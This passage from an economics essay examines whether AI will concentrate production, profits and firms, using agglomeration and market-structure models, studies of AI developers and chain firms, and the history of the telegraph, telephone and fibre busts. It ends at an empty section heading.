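The profit can go to yet another country. Baldwin and Krugman distinguish the capital that firms use in a country from the capital that its residents own, because a country's output and its income can differ. A country could therefore have many data centres and heavy AI use while most of the profit went to shareholders abroad, and a country with hardly any chips could receive a large income from AI.

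### What changes when the worker is a model that can be copied

In Krugman's model, clusters grow because workers who move from one region to another take their labour and spending with them. An AI model can be copied to a server in a second region and keep running in the first. The copy adds no customers where it runs, because it earns no wage and buys nothing. The cycle in which workers attract firms and firms attract workers still applies to the people who build AI but not to the AI itself.

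Chips are more like Krugman's workers, since a chip in Texas can't also be in Kenya. While chips are scarce, regions compete for them. But suppliers can make more, and a chip, unlike a worker, has no preference about where it is located.

Increasing returns still exist, but they take a different form. A manufacturer that opens a second factory has to pay the fixed cost again, whereas an AI developer pays for training once and can then run the same model in many countries. Each extra data centre has its own building costs but doesn't need another training run. The developer can therefore spread production around the world and keep the full benefit of its scale, so one firm could serve every market without any region becoming the core of production.

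Lower wages also do less to draw firms back to the periphery. The cost of running a model is mostly chips and buildings, so a country with wages at a quarter of the American level can't offer inference at a quarter of the price. Cheap electricity is a stronger draw, but electricity is a small part of the cost. Poorer countries may therefore find it harder to attract AI production than the South in Krugman and Venables' model found it to attract factories.

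Lower wages still matter for the human part of the work. In the contract example, nearly all of the $18.50 total goes to the lawyer who checks the model's review. A lawyer paid half as much would save about $9, more than 400 times the price of the model's work. If a remote lawyer can do the checking, Puga's argument applies, and the work may go where such lawyers are cheaper. Wages will matter in this way only as long as clients want a person to check.

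### Kikuchi's attempt to add AI to the models

*AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics* (Kikuchi, 2025) adds five effects of AI to Krugman's framework and tests the result on Tokyo. In the theory, AI spreads knowledge between places over digital links, is more productive where networks and skills are good, makes remote collaboration easier, raises the output of skilled workers, and is more useful in a place when connected places also use it.

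Some of these effects strengthen the core, where networks and skilled workers already are, while easier remote collaboration weakens it. Krugman and Puga calculate the point at which one set of forces overtakes the other. Kikuchi does not, so the theory is compatible with either more or less concentration. Kikuchi's model also has no explicit delivery cost. Distance affects how knowledge spreads but not the price a distant buyer pays, so the model can't show what happens as τ approaches 1.

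Kikuchi also assumes that the total amount of AI across all locations is fixed at any moment, like the totals of workers and capital. This is reasonable for chips in the short run but not for software, because one district can start using a model without another giving it up. Fixing the total makes places compete for AI even where they have no need to.

The empirical part covers Tokyo's 23 central wards and six industries from 2000 to 2023. Using five statistical methods, Kikuchi estimates that concentration rose by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points after a ward adopted AI. The increase was 8.4 points in the industries he classes as most ready for AI, such as finance and information technology. In the least ready, such as retail, it was 1.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

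These figures may not measure the effect of AI. Wards with good networks and many technology companies probably adopted it early and were also likely to attract more firms anyway. One of the five methods is meant to address this by predicting AI adoption from older features of each ward, such as its fibre network in 2000 and its distance from technology companies' headquarters. But those features could attract firms even without AI. The equation, as Kikuchi writes it, also includes a separate constant for every ward, which would absorb all of these features because none of them changes over time.

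Even if the estimates are right, they cover only firms that use AI in one city, where people can live in one ward and work in another. They don't show where developers will build models or who will receive the profit, and the data stop in 2023, before most businesses had used the current kind of AI for long. Kikuchi's forecasts for 2050 range from a 25 percent fall in central Tokyo's concentration to a 19 percent rise. The forecasts vary assumptions about births, immigration and economic crises as well as the rate of AI adoption, so the range doesn't isolate AI's effect.

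## Why might a few firms come to serve every market?

Krugman's model can't predict how many firms there will be. Cheaper delivery affects that number because a firm that can reach more buyers can recover a larger fixed cost.

### What happens when separate markets merge

Suppose ten towns each spend 100 on a service, and delivery between towns is so expensive that people buy only from local firms. A firm pays 25 to enter a town's market and then a constant cost for each unit it makes.

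The firms compete in quantities, meaning each decides how much to supply and the price adjusts until buyers take it all. If buyers spend a fixed total of S and n firms share the market, the price is n/(n − 1) times marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Each firm earns S/n² before paying for entry.

With two firms in a town, the price is twice marginal cost. Half of the 100 pays for production and the firms split the rest, so each earns 25 and just recovers its entry cost. A third firm would cut each firm's earnings to about 11, so it stays out. The ten towns have 20 firms in total.

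If delivery is free, the towns form a single market of 1,000. Twenty firms would earn only 2.50 each, so most of them would lose money. Six firms would earn about 28 each, and a seventh would cut that to about 20, so the market can support six.

| | Ten separate towns | One market, entry costs 25 | One market, entry costs 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in total | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Firms each buyer can choose from | 2 | 6 | 2 |
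| Price, as a multiple of marginal cost | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Each firm's share of all sales | 5% | 17% | 50% |

When entry costs 25, fourteen firms disappear, but buyers can choose from three times as many suppliers and pay 40 percent less. The economy also pays the entry cost six times instead of twenty.

The towns' markets begin to overlap long before delivery is free. If the local price is twice marginal cost, a firm in another town can sell there at a profit as soon as the delivery cost τ falls below 2.

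### When the entry cost grows with the market

If entry always costs 25, a larger market supports more firms, but their number grows more slowly than the market does. A market of 4,000 has room for twelve firms, twice as many as a market of 1,000.

But a firm that can sell to ten towns also has ten times as much to gain from a better product. If spending more on research or advertising wins customers, rivals will keep outspending each other. Suppose this raises the entry cost from 25 to 250. The merged market then has room for only two firms, and the price returns to twice marginal cost. Buyers still choose between two firms, and the same two now serve every town. Buyers may nonetheless gain if the extra spending has improved the service.

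In 1991, the economist John Sutton set out the link between concentration and sunk costs, which a firm can't get back by leaving the market. If the sunk cost rises in proportion to the market, growth never makes room for more firms. In an example where entry costs a quarter of what buyers spend, there are two firms whether the market is worth 100 or 100 million.

A firm can win many more customers by spending more only if the money buys quality that most customers want. A wedding photographer who spent ten times as much on equipment would probably not get ten times as many bookings. But an AI developer that spends more on training gets a model that is better at law, programming and medicine at once.

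### National chains and local choice

In the towns example, whether concentration rises or falls depends on the area over which it is measured. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 when there are many small firms. When the towns merge and entry still costs 25, the index rises from 0.05 to 0.17 for all ten towns together but falls from 0.5 to 0.17 for a single town.

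*Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) found the same divergence in the United States between 1990 and 2014. National concentration rose in most industries, but average concentration within cities, counties and postal areas fell, most quickly in the smallest areas. Industries with falling local concentration accounted for 78 percent of employment. When Walmart opened a store, the concentration index for its postal area fell by 0.15. Some local shops closed, but the total number of shops still rose by about three for every four that Walmart opened.

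*The Industrial Revolution in Services* (Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg, 2023) attributes the spread of service chains to computers and new management methods. Restaurants and hospitals can't ship their services from one large plant, but these have let them copy one way of working in many places. The Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain, develops its dishes in a central kitchen in California and has them on menus across the country seven weeks after the managers learn to make them. Between 2003 and 2018 it grew from 61 restaurants to 214, and its headquarters staff grew from 140 to 450.

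In their model, a firm can pay a higher fixed cost to lower its costs at every location. For example, if scheduling software costs $1 million and saves $10,000 per restaurant, it pays off for a chain with more than 100 restaurants. The most productive firms gain most from such investments, and their lower costs then let them profitably open in towns that were previously too small.

Data on 445 American industries from 1977 to 2013 fit this account. In industries where firms added more locations, employment in headquarters and research also grew faster. The share of jobs at the top tenth of firms rose by about 15 percentage points in the smallest cities but hardly changed in the largest. The leading local firm's share of jobs fell everywhere, but local concentration measured by sales rose in the largest cities, so competition did not increase everywhere. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg had no data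 on profit margins, so they couldn't test directly whether more local rivals meant lower margins.

An AI service can reach every town without opening a branch there. If all towns buy from the same suppliers, local and national concentration are the same, and a buyer's choice depends on how many suppliers survive nationally. A town with two law firms has more choice once six AI suppliers also serve it. If the law firms then close and only two AI suppliers remain, the town is back to two suppliers.

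### Efficient firms can spread too far

Expansion by the best firms can raise productivity at first and slow its growth later. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*, model an economy in which some firms are permanently more efficient than others, perhaps because their logistics or business methods are hard to copy. Each extra product line costs more to manage than the last, which keeps the efficient firms from taking over everything. When managing many lines becomes cheaper, they expand. A 2019 version of the paper suggested that advances in information technology might have lowered these management costs.

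Efficient firms raise productivity in the lines they enter. But as they enter more lines, a firm trying to take over a line with a better product is more likely to face an efficient rival, and its profit depends on how far ahead of that rival it is. Suppose each innovation makes a product 25 percent better, and efficient firms get 10 percent more output from each worker than inefficient ones. An efficient innovator earns 27 cents of profit on each dollar of sales when it displaces an inefficient firm but only 20 cents when it displaces an efficient one. An inefficient innovator that displaces an efficient firm earns 12 cents. Innovation therefore becomes less profitable as efficient firms expand, and firms do less of it.

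American productivity growth did rise and fall in this way, from 0.8 percent a year in 1988–1995 to 2.1 percent in 1996–2005 and 0.4 percent in 2006–2019. When Aghion and colleagues fitted the model to the data, cheaper management of many product lines accounted for 0.25 of the 0.42 percentage points by which growth fell between the first period and the last, but for less than a quarter of the temporary burst. In the model, people ended up worse off by the equivalent of 0.12 percent of consumption. In another version, where large firms' efficiency lead widens instead, the loss was 3.28 percent. Because they chose the size of these changes to match the observed rise in concentration, the results show that the mechanism could be this strong but not that it caused the slowdown.

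AI developers don't seem discouraged yet from trying to overtake the leaders. On OpenRouter, new models quickly take revenue from the leading ones, so the reward for overtaking them must still be large enough to attract rivals.

### Why AI may have room for only a few developers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into the main training run, the much cheaper fine-tuning that adapts a model to a particular use, and inference. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check code, so a developer can spread the cost of one training run over many buyers in many industries. Developers can also predict fairly well how much more computing will improve a model, which makes very large investments less risky. Under these conditions, sunk costs tend to grow with the size of the market.

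The number of developers that can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than sales. Suppose a market starts with sales of 1,000 and an entry cost of 25, as in the merged towns. Suppose also that sales double each year while training costs grow 3.5-fold, the current rate according to Epoch AI. The number of firms that can cover their costs then falls from six to four after one year, three after two and two after three. If sales also grow 3.5-fold a year, there is room for six throughout. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or sales will grow faster.

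Any fall in the number of firms would happen quickly in AI, because developers must keep paying to train new models. A railway company that can't recover the cost of its track may keep running trains for decades, but an AI developer that can't afford its next training run soon has an outdated product.

Korinek and Vipra describe several other advantages for established developers:

- **Chips.** Training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and Nvidia supplied almost all of those sold for data centres when they were writing. New developers depend on the same scarce supply as their larger rivals.
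- **Talent.** Researchers want to work where there is plenty of computing and where other good researchers are, so a newcomer usually has to pay extra to hire them away.
- **Users.** Conversations with customers provide data for improving the next model. This matters less than it does for a search engine, because most gains in quality come from elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can even help firms that are behind, if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before.
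- **Better tools.** Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the one with the best internal model may build the next one faster and pull further ahead.

The last of these could be the strongest, because a lead in capability would make the next lead easier to win. It would matter less if further progress became harder as fast as the lead made it easier. A rival could also catch up by learning the leader's methods or buying its best tools.

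Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, can help or hurt buyers. Suppose a chip maker and a model developer each charge 25 percent more than their costs. The final price is 1.56 times the original cost, whereas one company doing both jobs with a single 25 percent markup would charge 1.25 times. But a company that sells computing to its rivals can give its own model better terms, and a company that owns popular office software can build in its own model and leave others out. Google, for example, designs chips, trains models and puts them into its e-mail and documents.

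A dominant AI supplier could also reduce the number of firms in the industries it sells to. Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) studies a supplier that charges both for each use and for access. The usage charge raises its customers' running costs, and the access fee works like an extra entry cost. If people spend 1,000 on an industry in which each firm has fixed costs of 10 and charges 25 percent more than its running costs, the industry can support 20 firms. An access fee of 10 per firm halves that number, which leaves buyers with less variety. A regulator who caps only one of the charges may achieve little, because the supplier can raise the other.

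In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that concentration is built into the way companies now develop AI, because progress depends on ever more computing, data and infrastructure, and firms that already have these can add to them more easily. This assumes that buyers will keep paying for the extra capability. If last year's model is good enough for most contract reviews, a developer that spends ten times as much on the next one won't win all the reviews.

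### Rivals, switching and open-weight models

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra's first draft described OpenAI as having a clear technical lead. By November 2024 they had to revise this, as 16 laboratories had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had taken only 17 months to reach the top three. This shows that a large early lead can disappear quickly, although xAI had to spend a great deal to catch up.

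Prices were also so low that developers barely covered the cost of running their models. The low prices helped buyers, but they don't show that the market will stay competitive. If two developers sell the same thing and buyers always choose the cheaper one, each undercuts the other until the price equals marginal cost, and neither recovers its training cost. Fierce price competition can therefore leave room for fewer firms than the milder competition in the towns example. Many digital platforms lost large sums for years before a few survivors earned large profits, and Korinek and Vipra think the same could happen in AI.

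If customers can move to another provider in an afternoon, even two developers may have to keep prices low. But a developer that can't keep its customers may never earn back the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so easy switching can also discourage new firms from entering. Switching is harder for people on flat monthly subscriptions, since using another provider means paying for a second subscription. To make switching easier, Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards and services that offer several providers' models for one fee.

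Open-weight models let a company sell a model's services without paying to train it. The company needs only to download the model, rent chips and find customers. If entering the merged market this way cost 0.4 instead of 25, the market would have room for 50 firms, and the price would be only 2 percent above marginal cost. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, so buyers who can accept a slightly older model may have dozens of suppliers even if only two or three companies train the newest ones.

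Somebody still has to pay to train open-weight models, however. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising and, being behind the leading developers, would have found it hard to sell them. A developer that catches up may prefer to charge. Open-weight models will limit concentration for as long as companies or governments have a reason to fund them other than selling them.

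### Who should make the decisions?

Even if many developers sell AI, the firms that use it could become larger and more centralised. A café chain, for example, might use AI to run hundreds of cafés that independent owners now run.

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a model of ownership to examine what happens if AI can collect and process all of that knowledge. The model has a headquarters and two local managers who each run a café. Either the managers or the headquarters can own the cafés. Everyone decides how much effort to put into tasks such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. Afterwards they bargain over the income, and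 each share depends on what that person contributes. A manager who owns a café can insist on a larger share because they could run it alone if the bargaining failed.

Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination gain λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when the headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The local autonomy α is the value of a manager's effort when the manager owns a café and runs it alone, as a fraction of its value when the manager runs it with the headquarters. If α = 0.2, effort is worth 20 percent as much without the headquarters.

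Each share is what the headquarters or one of the two managers would add, on average, if the three joined the business in a random order. The managers can't work together without the headquarters, so a manager who arrives before it, which happens half of the time, adds only what one person can do alone. One time in six the manager arrives to find only the headquarters there, and one time in three the manager arrives last.

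Let v be the value of a manager's extra effort in one café with the headquarters' help. Under local ownership, the manager's reward for that effort includes v/6 from working with the headquarters and αv/2 from being able to work alone. Under central ownership, the manager has no café to run alone, but the first part grows to λv/6. The reward for arriving last is the same in both cases. Managers therefore try harder under central ownership if

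λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

The headquarters always puts in more effort when it owns the cafés. So if λ is above this threshold, everyone puts in more effort and central ownership produces more. To pass the threshold, coordination has to make effort worth more than 1.6 times as much when α = 0.2, and more than 2.5 times as much when α = 0.5. Below the threshold, central ownership can still produce more if the headquarters' own effort matters enough.

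That calculation assumes the headquarters can use what the managers know. If a manager's knowledge can't be written down or passed on, a café is worth nothing to the headquarters without that manager. Central ownership then takes away the manager's ability to work alone and gains nothing, so local ownership is better however large λ is. AI matters in the model because it can turn local knowledge into something the headquarters can own. Sales records can show which products a neighbourhood buys, and transcripts can record how a good salesperson deals with a complaint.

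The headquarters must also be able to process all this knowledge. In a version with 100 managers and α = 0.2, the threshold for λ is about 2.4 if the headquarters can handle only half the branches and about 1.2 if it can handle them all.

Retailers were centralising decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops, used a computer system to tell managers when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that the four largest American retailers' share of national sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. This shows that central control can go with growing chains, but shoppers did not necessarily have fewer stores to choose from, because local concentration was falling in much of retail over the same period.

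Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why decisions might stay local. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a nurse notices in a patient's face, and AI may do badly in rare situations with little data. Even AI systems may need to act locally when messages take too long to arrive, as in high-speed trading or on Mars. Laws on mergers, privacy and professional licences can prevent centralisation, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but laws and preferences could last much longer.

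Cheap copying can also work against concentration. The same technology that lets a headquarters learn what its branches know can give a small firm expertise that only a headquarters used to have, just as the AI assistant for customer-support agents helped novices most. A café owner who can rent good planning software for a few dollars a month can do more alone, which raises α. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for λ rises from 1.6 to 2.8.

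Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can spread outwards like this, but they expect centralisation to win where coordination is very valuable. They are probably right about a delivery fleet, where each van's best route depends on where the others are going. Two law offices in different cities have much less to coordinate, so if both can buy the same AI, their owners may have little reason to sell to a chain.

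## What did the telegraph and the telephone do to markets, cities and network owners?

The telegraph was the first technology to carry detailed business news much faster than a ship, a train or a horse. From the 1840s it let merchants and brokers act on prices in distant cities, and after 1876 the telephone let managers discuss them. Moving goods still took as long and cost about as much as before, so historians can isolate the effects of faster information fairly clearly.

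### One cable and the price of cotton

Cotton made up more than half of American exports in the mid-nineteenth century. Merchants bought it in New York, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it there to the mills. News from Liverpool took about ten days to arrive by steamship, and the cotton took at least as long to go the other way. A merchant therefore had to guess the selling price from Liverpool news that would be about twenty days old when the cotton arrived.

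On 28 July 1866 a transatlantic telegraph cable cut the news delay to about a day, so the guess had to cover about eleven days. Four earlier attempts had failed and nobody could have known when the fifth would succeed, which makes the cable a good natural experiment. For *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018), Steinwender collected prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers in both ports for 604 working days, covering a year before the cable and a year after.

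| Daily average | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Bales shipped from New York to Liverpool | 460 | 632 |

The price gap fell by 0.91 pence, or 35 percent, and its variance, a measure of how widely it swings, fell by 93 percent. Freight costs don't explain the change, because the gap fell by the same amount after Steinwender subtracted them. The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, and cotton prices fell in both ports over the two years, so some of the rise in shipments may have causes other than the cable. But delays from slow ships before the cable and from breakdowns after it also widened the price gap, by about 23 percent for each extra day.

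Steinwender estimates that the transatlantic telegraph cable was worth 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of this came from merchants sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more of it.

Cheaper information did not concentrate the trade among fewer merchants. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index stayed at about 0.05, the same as for twenty firms of equal size. Both exchanges gave merchants the telegraphed prices free of charge, so no firm could gain much by hearing them first. A year is too short to show slower changes, though, such as the growth of transatlantic trading in cotton futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date), which took off only in the 1870s.

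Financial markets changed in a similar way. *Technology, communication and the performance of financial markets, 1840-1975* (Garbade and Silber, 1978) compared prices of the same assets in different cities and found that the domestic telegraph and the Atlantic cable quickly narrowed the differences. A shared electronic record of stock trades, introduced in 1975, had little effect, probably because brokers already had the news within minutes. *Three Episodes in Nineteenth Century United States Banking and Finance* (2003) followed one security traded in both New York and London and found some evidence that the delay between the two markets fell from ten days to none.

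### Did trading move to a few exchanges?

Once a broker in Philadelphia could see New York prices, customers could choose where to trade. Most people want to trade where there are already many buyers and sellers, because they can deal quickly and the bid-ask spread, the gap between the buying and selling price, is narrow. Each new customer narrows the spread further. This is a form of agglomeration that doesn't require anyone to relocate.

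In the 1830s, the stock exchanges in New York, Philadelphia and Boston each served local investors. *NYSE's Rise to Pre-eminence* (Garg, 2024) dates the New York exchange's rise to 1851–1852, when the telegraph became reliable enough for the three to compete, and attributes its success to greater efficiency. The other two survived as regional exchanges.

In the second half of 1927 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) traded nearly 250 million shares, while Chicago, the busiest regional exchange for which figures exist, traded 6.8 million. *Competition Among the Exchanges before the SEC* (White, 2013) measures each exchange's importance by the price of a seat, the right to trade there, multiplied by the number of seats. By this measure the NYSE accounted for about 90 percent of the combined value of all American exchanges from 1908 onward.

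The NYSE's share then fell to three quarters during the boom of the 1920s, when communications were better than ever. New industries such as aircraft needed capital but were hard for investors to judge, and rival exchanges had looser listing rules. The NYSE had also fixed its membership at 1,100, so its floor became congested when trading surged. White finds the same pattern in the nineteenth century, when rival exchanges grew up around railway, mining and oil shares that the NYSE was slow to accept. In 1869 it had to merge with one of them, the Open Board of Stock Brokers, which had won business by trading continuously instead of twice a day.

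Rivals could reduce trading costs even when they stayed small. For about 40 years, the Consolidated Exchange in New York traded many of the same shares as the NYSE, with about 23 percent of the NYSE's volume. Spreads on the NYSE fell by more than 10 percent when the competition began and rose again after the Consolidated closed.

Exchanges and governments also decided who got the fast connections. Britain's Post Office, which ran the domestic telegraph from 1870, earned a great deal from the London Stock Exchange. When several provincial exchanges asked for direct wires to one another in the 1880s, the Post Office refused and connected them only to London. A manager of the Liverpool exchange estimated that Liverpool sent London twenty times as much business as it got back. In the United States, the New York market's efficient wires helped it attract trading in leading securities, according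 to *The work of the Stock Exchange*, an early twentieth-century account. By then traders could no longer use New York's continuous quotations to profit from price differences with other American exchanges.

Whether a communication technology draws people together may depend on where its messages arrive. In 1846 the Cincinnati Merchants' Exchange, a hall where traders met at midday, was struggling, and only six kinds of goods were sold on its first day under new management. Its members lobbied to have the city's first telegraph line end in their building, and in August 1847 it did. Scharlott, in *Communication Technology Transforms the Marketplace*, describes how merchants then had to come to the hall for news from other cities. Near the end of the century, telephones and tickers, which printed incoming prices, brought the same news to every office. Merchants stopped coming, and the exchange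 declined.

### Head offices downtown, factories elsewhere

Before the telephone, a manufacturer usually kept the office beside the factory, because someone had to carry every instruction by hand. Ithiel de Sola Pool and Jean Gottmann argued in Pool's edited collection *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977) that the telephone let managers move to downtown offices near banks, lawyers and customers, while factories and homes could move to cheaper land further out. Skyscrapers also depended on telephones, since the lifts could not have carried all the messengers. Pool and Gottmann argued from historical examples and did not measure how much of the change the telephone caused.

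Duranton and Puga (2001) model the idea in *From sectoral to functional urban specialisation*. Each firm has a head office and a factory. Head offices in every industry buy similar services, such as law, banking and advertising, which are cheaper where there are many suppliers. Factories buy parts that only their own industry uses, so they do best near other factories in the same industry. Large cities are crowded and expensive, so employers there must pay higher wages.

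A firm that separates the two has to manage the factory from a distance. Duranton and Puga treat this as an iceberg cost ρ: if ρ = 1.2, the firm needs 20 percent more head-office work to get the same result. Suppose a firm in a medium-sized city spends 30 percent of its costs on its head office and 70 percent on its factory. Head-office work would cost 20 percent less in a large city, and the factory would cost 5 percent less to run in a small town full of similar factories. In their formula, the cost of separating, compared with staying in one place, is

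(0.8 × ρ)^0.3 × 0.95^0.7.

This is below 1 when ρ is less than about 1.41. At ρ = 1.5 the firm keeps everything together, and at ρ = 1.2 it saves nearly 5 percent by splitting. When many firms split, lawyers and advertisers follow the head offices to the large cities, which gives other firms more reason to split. Cities that used to specialise by industry, such as clothing or cars, then specialise by function, in management or in production.

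American data fit this. The table shows how many managers there were per production worker, compared with the national average.

| Population of the area in 2000 | 1950 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 million | +10% | +39% |
| 1.5 to 5 million | 0% | +26% |
| 75,000 to 250,000 | −2% | −21% |
| Under 75,000 | −4% | −50% |

Specialisation by industry within manufacturing fell from 0.430 in 1977 to 0.392 in 1997, on an index where 1 is close to complete specialisation. The share of manufacturing workers employed by firms with more than one location rose from 51 percent in 1939 to 73 percent in 1987. The same trend appeared in Germany in management and production between 1976 and 2002.

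The telephone doesn't fully explain why large and small American cities came to have different mixes of jobs, because it was already common in business by 1950, when those mixes were still similar. Motorways, air travel and later computers also made distant factories easier to manage, and the model's own example of ρ is the time managers lose travelling to the plant. Gervais, Markusen and Venables, in *Regional specialisation*, found that American states continued to specialise more by occupation and less by industry between 1990 and 2019, but they had no direct measure of the cost of splitting up production and used the passage of time as a proxy.

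Cheaper communication therefore spread out factory work but concentrated decisions about it in head offices, which stayed in large cities because they needed advisers nearby. According to Duranton and Puga, American head offices spent the equivalent of more than two thirds of their wage bill on legal, accounting and advertising services alone. If a company could buy equally good advice from anywhere, it could put its head office beside the factory and avoid the cost of managing it from a distance.

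### From 75 telegraph companies to one

The telegraph industry concentrated quickly. The United States had 75 telegraph companies by 1851, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. A message across the country might pass over several companies' wires, and at each join a clerk had to copy it out and the next company took a fee. A company that owned the whole route could be faster and make fewer mistakes, so buying a neighbouring line was worth more to a large network than to a small one. Western Union bought one line after another and in 1866 took over its last two big rivals.

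Telephones went through a similar cycle, but the law had more influence on it. Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept competitors out until 1893–1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered, and by 1907 they had about half of American telephones. Bell's parent company, AT&T, bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines, which made those companies' telephones less useful. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T agreed to connect independents, to stop buying competitors without permission and to give up the control of Western Union it had bought in 1909. For the next six decades it ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly.

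Calls became much cheaper during the monopoly. A three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70 in 1915 and $2.25 in 1960, even before allowing for inflation. Better cables, microwave radio and automatic switching let each line carry far more calls with fewer operators.

Microwave radio also let newcomers such as MCI compete with AT&T, because they could link two cities with a row of towers instead of laying cable along the whole route. Regulators gradually allowed this competition. In 1984, to settle a government antitrust case, AT&T gave up its local telephone networks, which became seven regional companies, and kept its long-distance business. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent to less than half by the late 1990s.

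The 1996 Telecommunications Act was meant to bring competition to local calls as well. The regional companies had to lease parts of their networks to rivals, and they could sell long-distance service once they had opened their markets. They mostly expanded by buying one another.

| Company at the end of 2006 | Parts of the old Bell system it had absorbed |
|---|---|
| AT&T | Southwestern Bell, Pacific Telesis, Ameritech, BellSouth and the long-distance company AT&T |
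| Verizon | Bell Atlantic and NYNEX |
| Qwest | US West |

The eight companies of 1984 had become three. Southwestern Bell, by then called SBC, had bought its former parent, AT&T, in 2005 and taken the AT&T name.

Call prices fell under the monopoly, during the competition and after the mergers, mostly because technology improved. Competition probably made carriers pass on savings sooner. Some of the fall after 1984 only shifted costs between customers. Long-distance callers had been subsidizing local lines, and regulators moved part of that cost to a fixed monthly charge that every household paid, even if it made no long-distance calls.

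Regulation had more influence over who owned the networks. Patents kept rivals out, courts and agencies let them in and then broke up the monopoly, and officials later approved mergers that rebuilt much of it. The new AT&T was weaker than the old one, because by 2006 many households could make calls by mobile phone or over a cable-television line.

### Overbuilding, price war, bankruptcy and takeover

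Between the 1996 Act and 2000, telephone companies and new entrants borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Suppose four carriers each borrow $1 billion to lay a cable along the same route. At 8 percent, each owes $80 million a year in interest, and running the cable costs another $10 million. An extra call or web page costs almost nothing to carry, so any carrier with spare capacity would rather cut its price than lose a customer.

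If the price war cuts each carrier's revenue to $20 million a year, all four keep operating because that exceeds their running costs, but none can pay its interest. One goes bankrupt, and a buyer gets its cable for $100 million. The buyer owes only $8 million a year in interest, so it can make a profit at prices that bankrupted the builder. If it buys the other three cables too, it can end the price war.

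Much of this happened between 2000 and 2006. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that several local carriers failed between 2000 and 2003, and that in 2002 WorldCom, which had bought MCI, filed for what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy. The network operator Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors, and Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom. Investors lost their money, but the fibre stayed in the ground, and the cheap capacity helped online shops, streaming and remote work grow.

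American railways had gone through the cycle earlier. Many lines failed after the financial panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the track. Their owners also had influence over legislators. Farmers still gained from the railways, because the track lasted for decades and the owners could charge for carrying grain but not take a share of the harvest. Regulators later limited the rates too.

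### Would an AI bust follow the same course?

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, warned in November that a railway-style bust could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (Wheeler 2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*). AI meets the main conditions for the cycle: developers spend heavily before the first sale, each extra answer costs little while chips are idle, and developers are already in a price war.

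The comparison is weakest on the assets left after a bust. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, because newer chips soon outperform it and heavy use wears it out. After a two-year bankruptcy, a new owner would get 23 more years from a fibre cable that lasts 25, but only one from a chip that lasts three. A newcomer could not build a business on such chips as internet companies did on cheap fibre.

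Chips may last longer than that when computing is scarce. Their rental price rose during 2026, which suggests that customers still wanted older ones. But a bust would bring a glut, and operators would probably switch off old chips first because they use more electricity for the same work. The buildings and power connections would last much longer. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects that utilities and infrastructure funds might buy these cheaply and use them to power the next phase of growth.

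The big cloud companies also differ from the telephone companies of the 1990s, most of which could not tell which websites were succeeding and did not run successful rivals to them. Kshirsagar argues that the cloud companies can see which uses of their AI services are growing and already sell their own software, so they could keep more of the gains. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could also keep buying new chips through a bust with profits from their other businesses. If so, short-lived chips make Wheeler's warning about takeovers more serious, because newcomers would have little cheap equipment to challenge the survivors with.

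Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to leftover fibre, because they don't wear out and they stay available after their developer fails. But they fall behind newer models, and a bust would probably cut funding for training their successors.

Regulators who act early must do so while the industry is still changing. The 1996 Act set rules for local and long-distance calls just as people were starting to use the internet. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, argues that the same difficulty applies to AI, because lawmakers tend to define the future in terms of what they already know, but that having no rules would let companies act in their own interest. Deciding in advance which takeovers to block may be easier than writing rules for the technology, since an agency can judge a merger without predicting what the next model will do.

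## What did computers and the internet do to the location of expert work?

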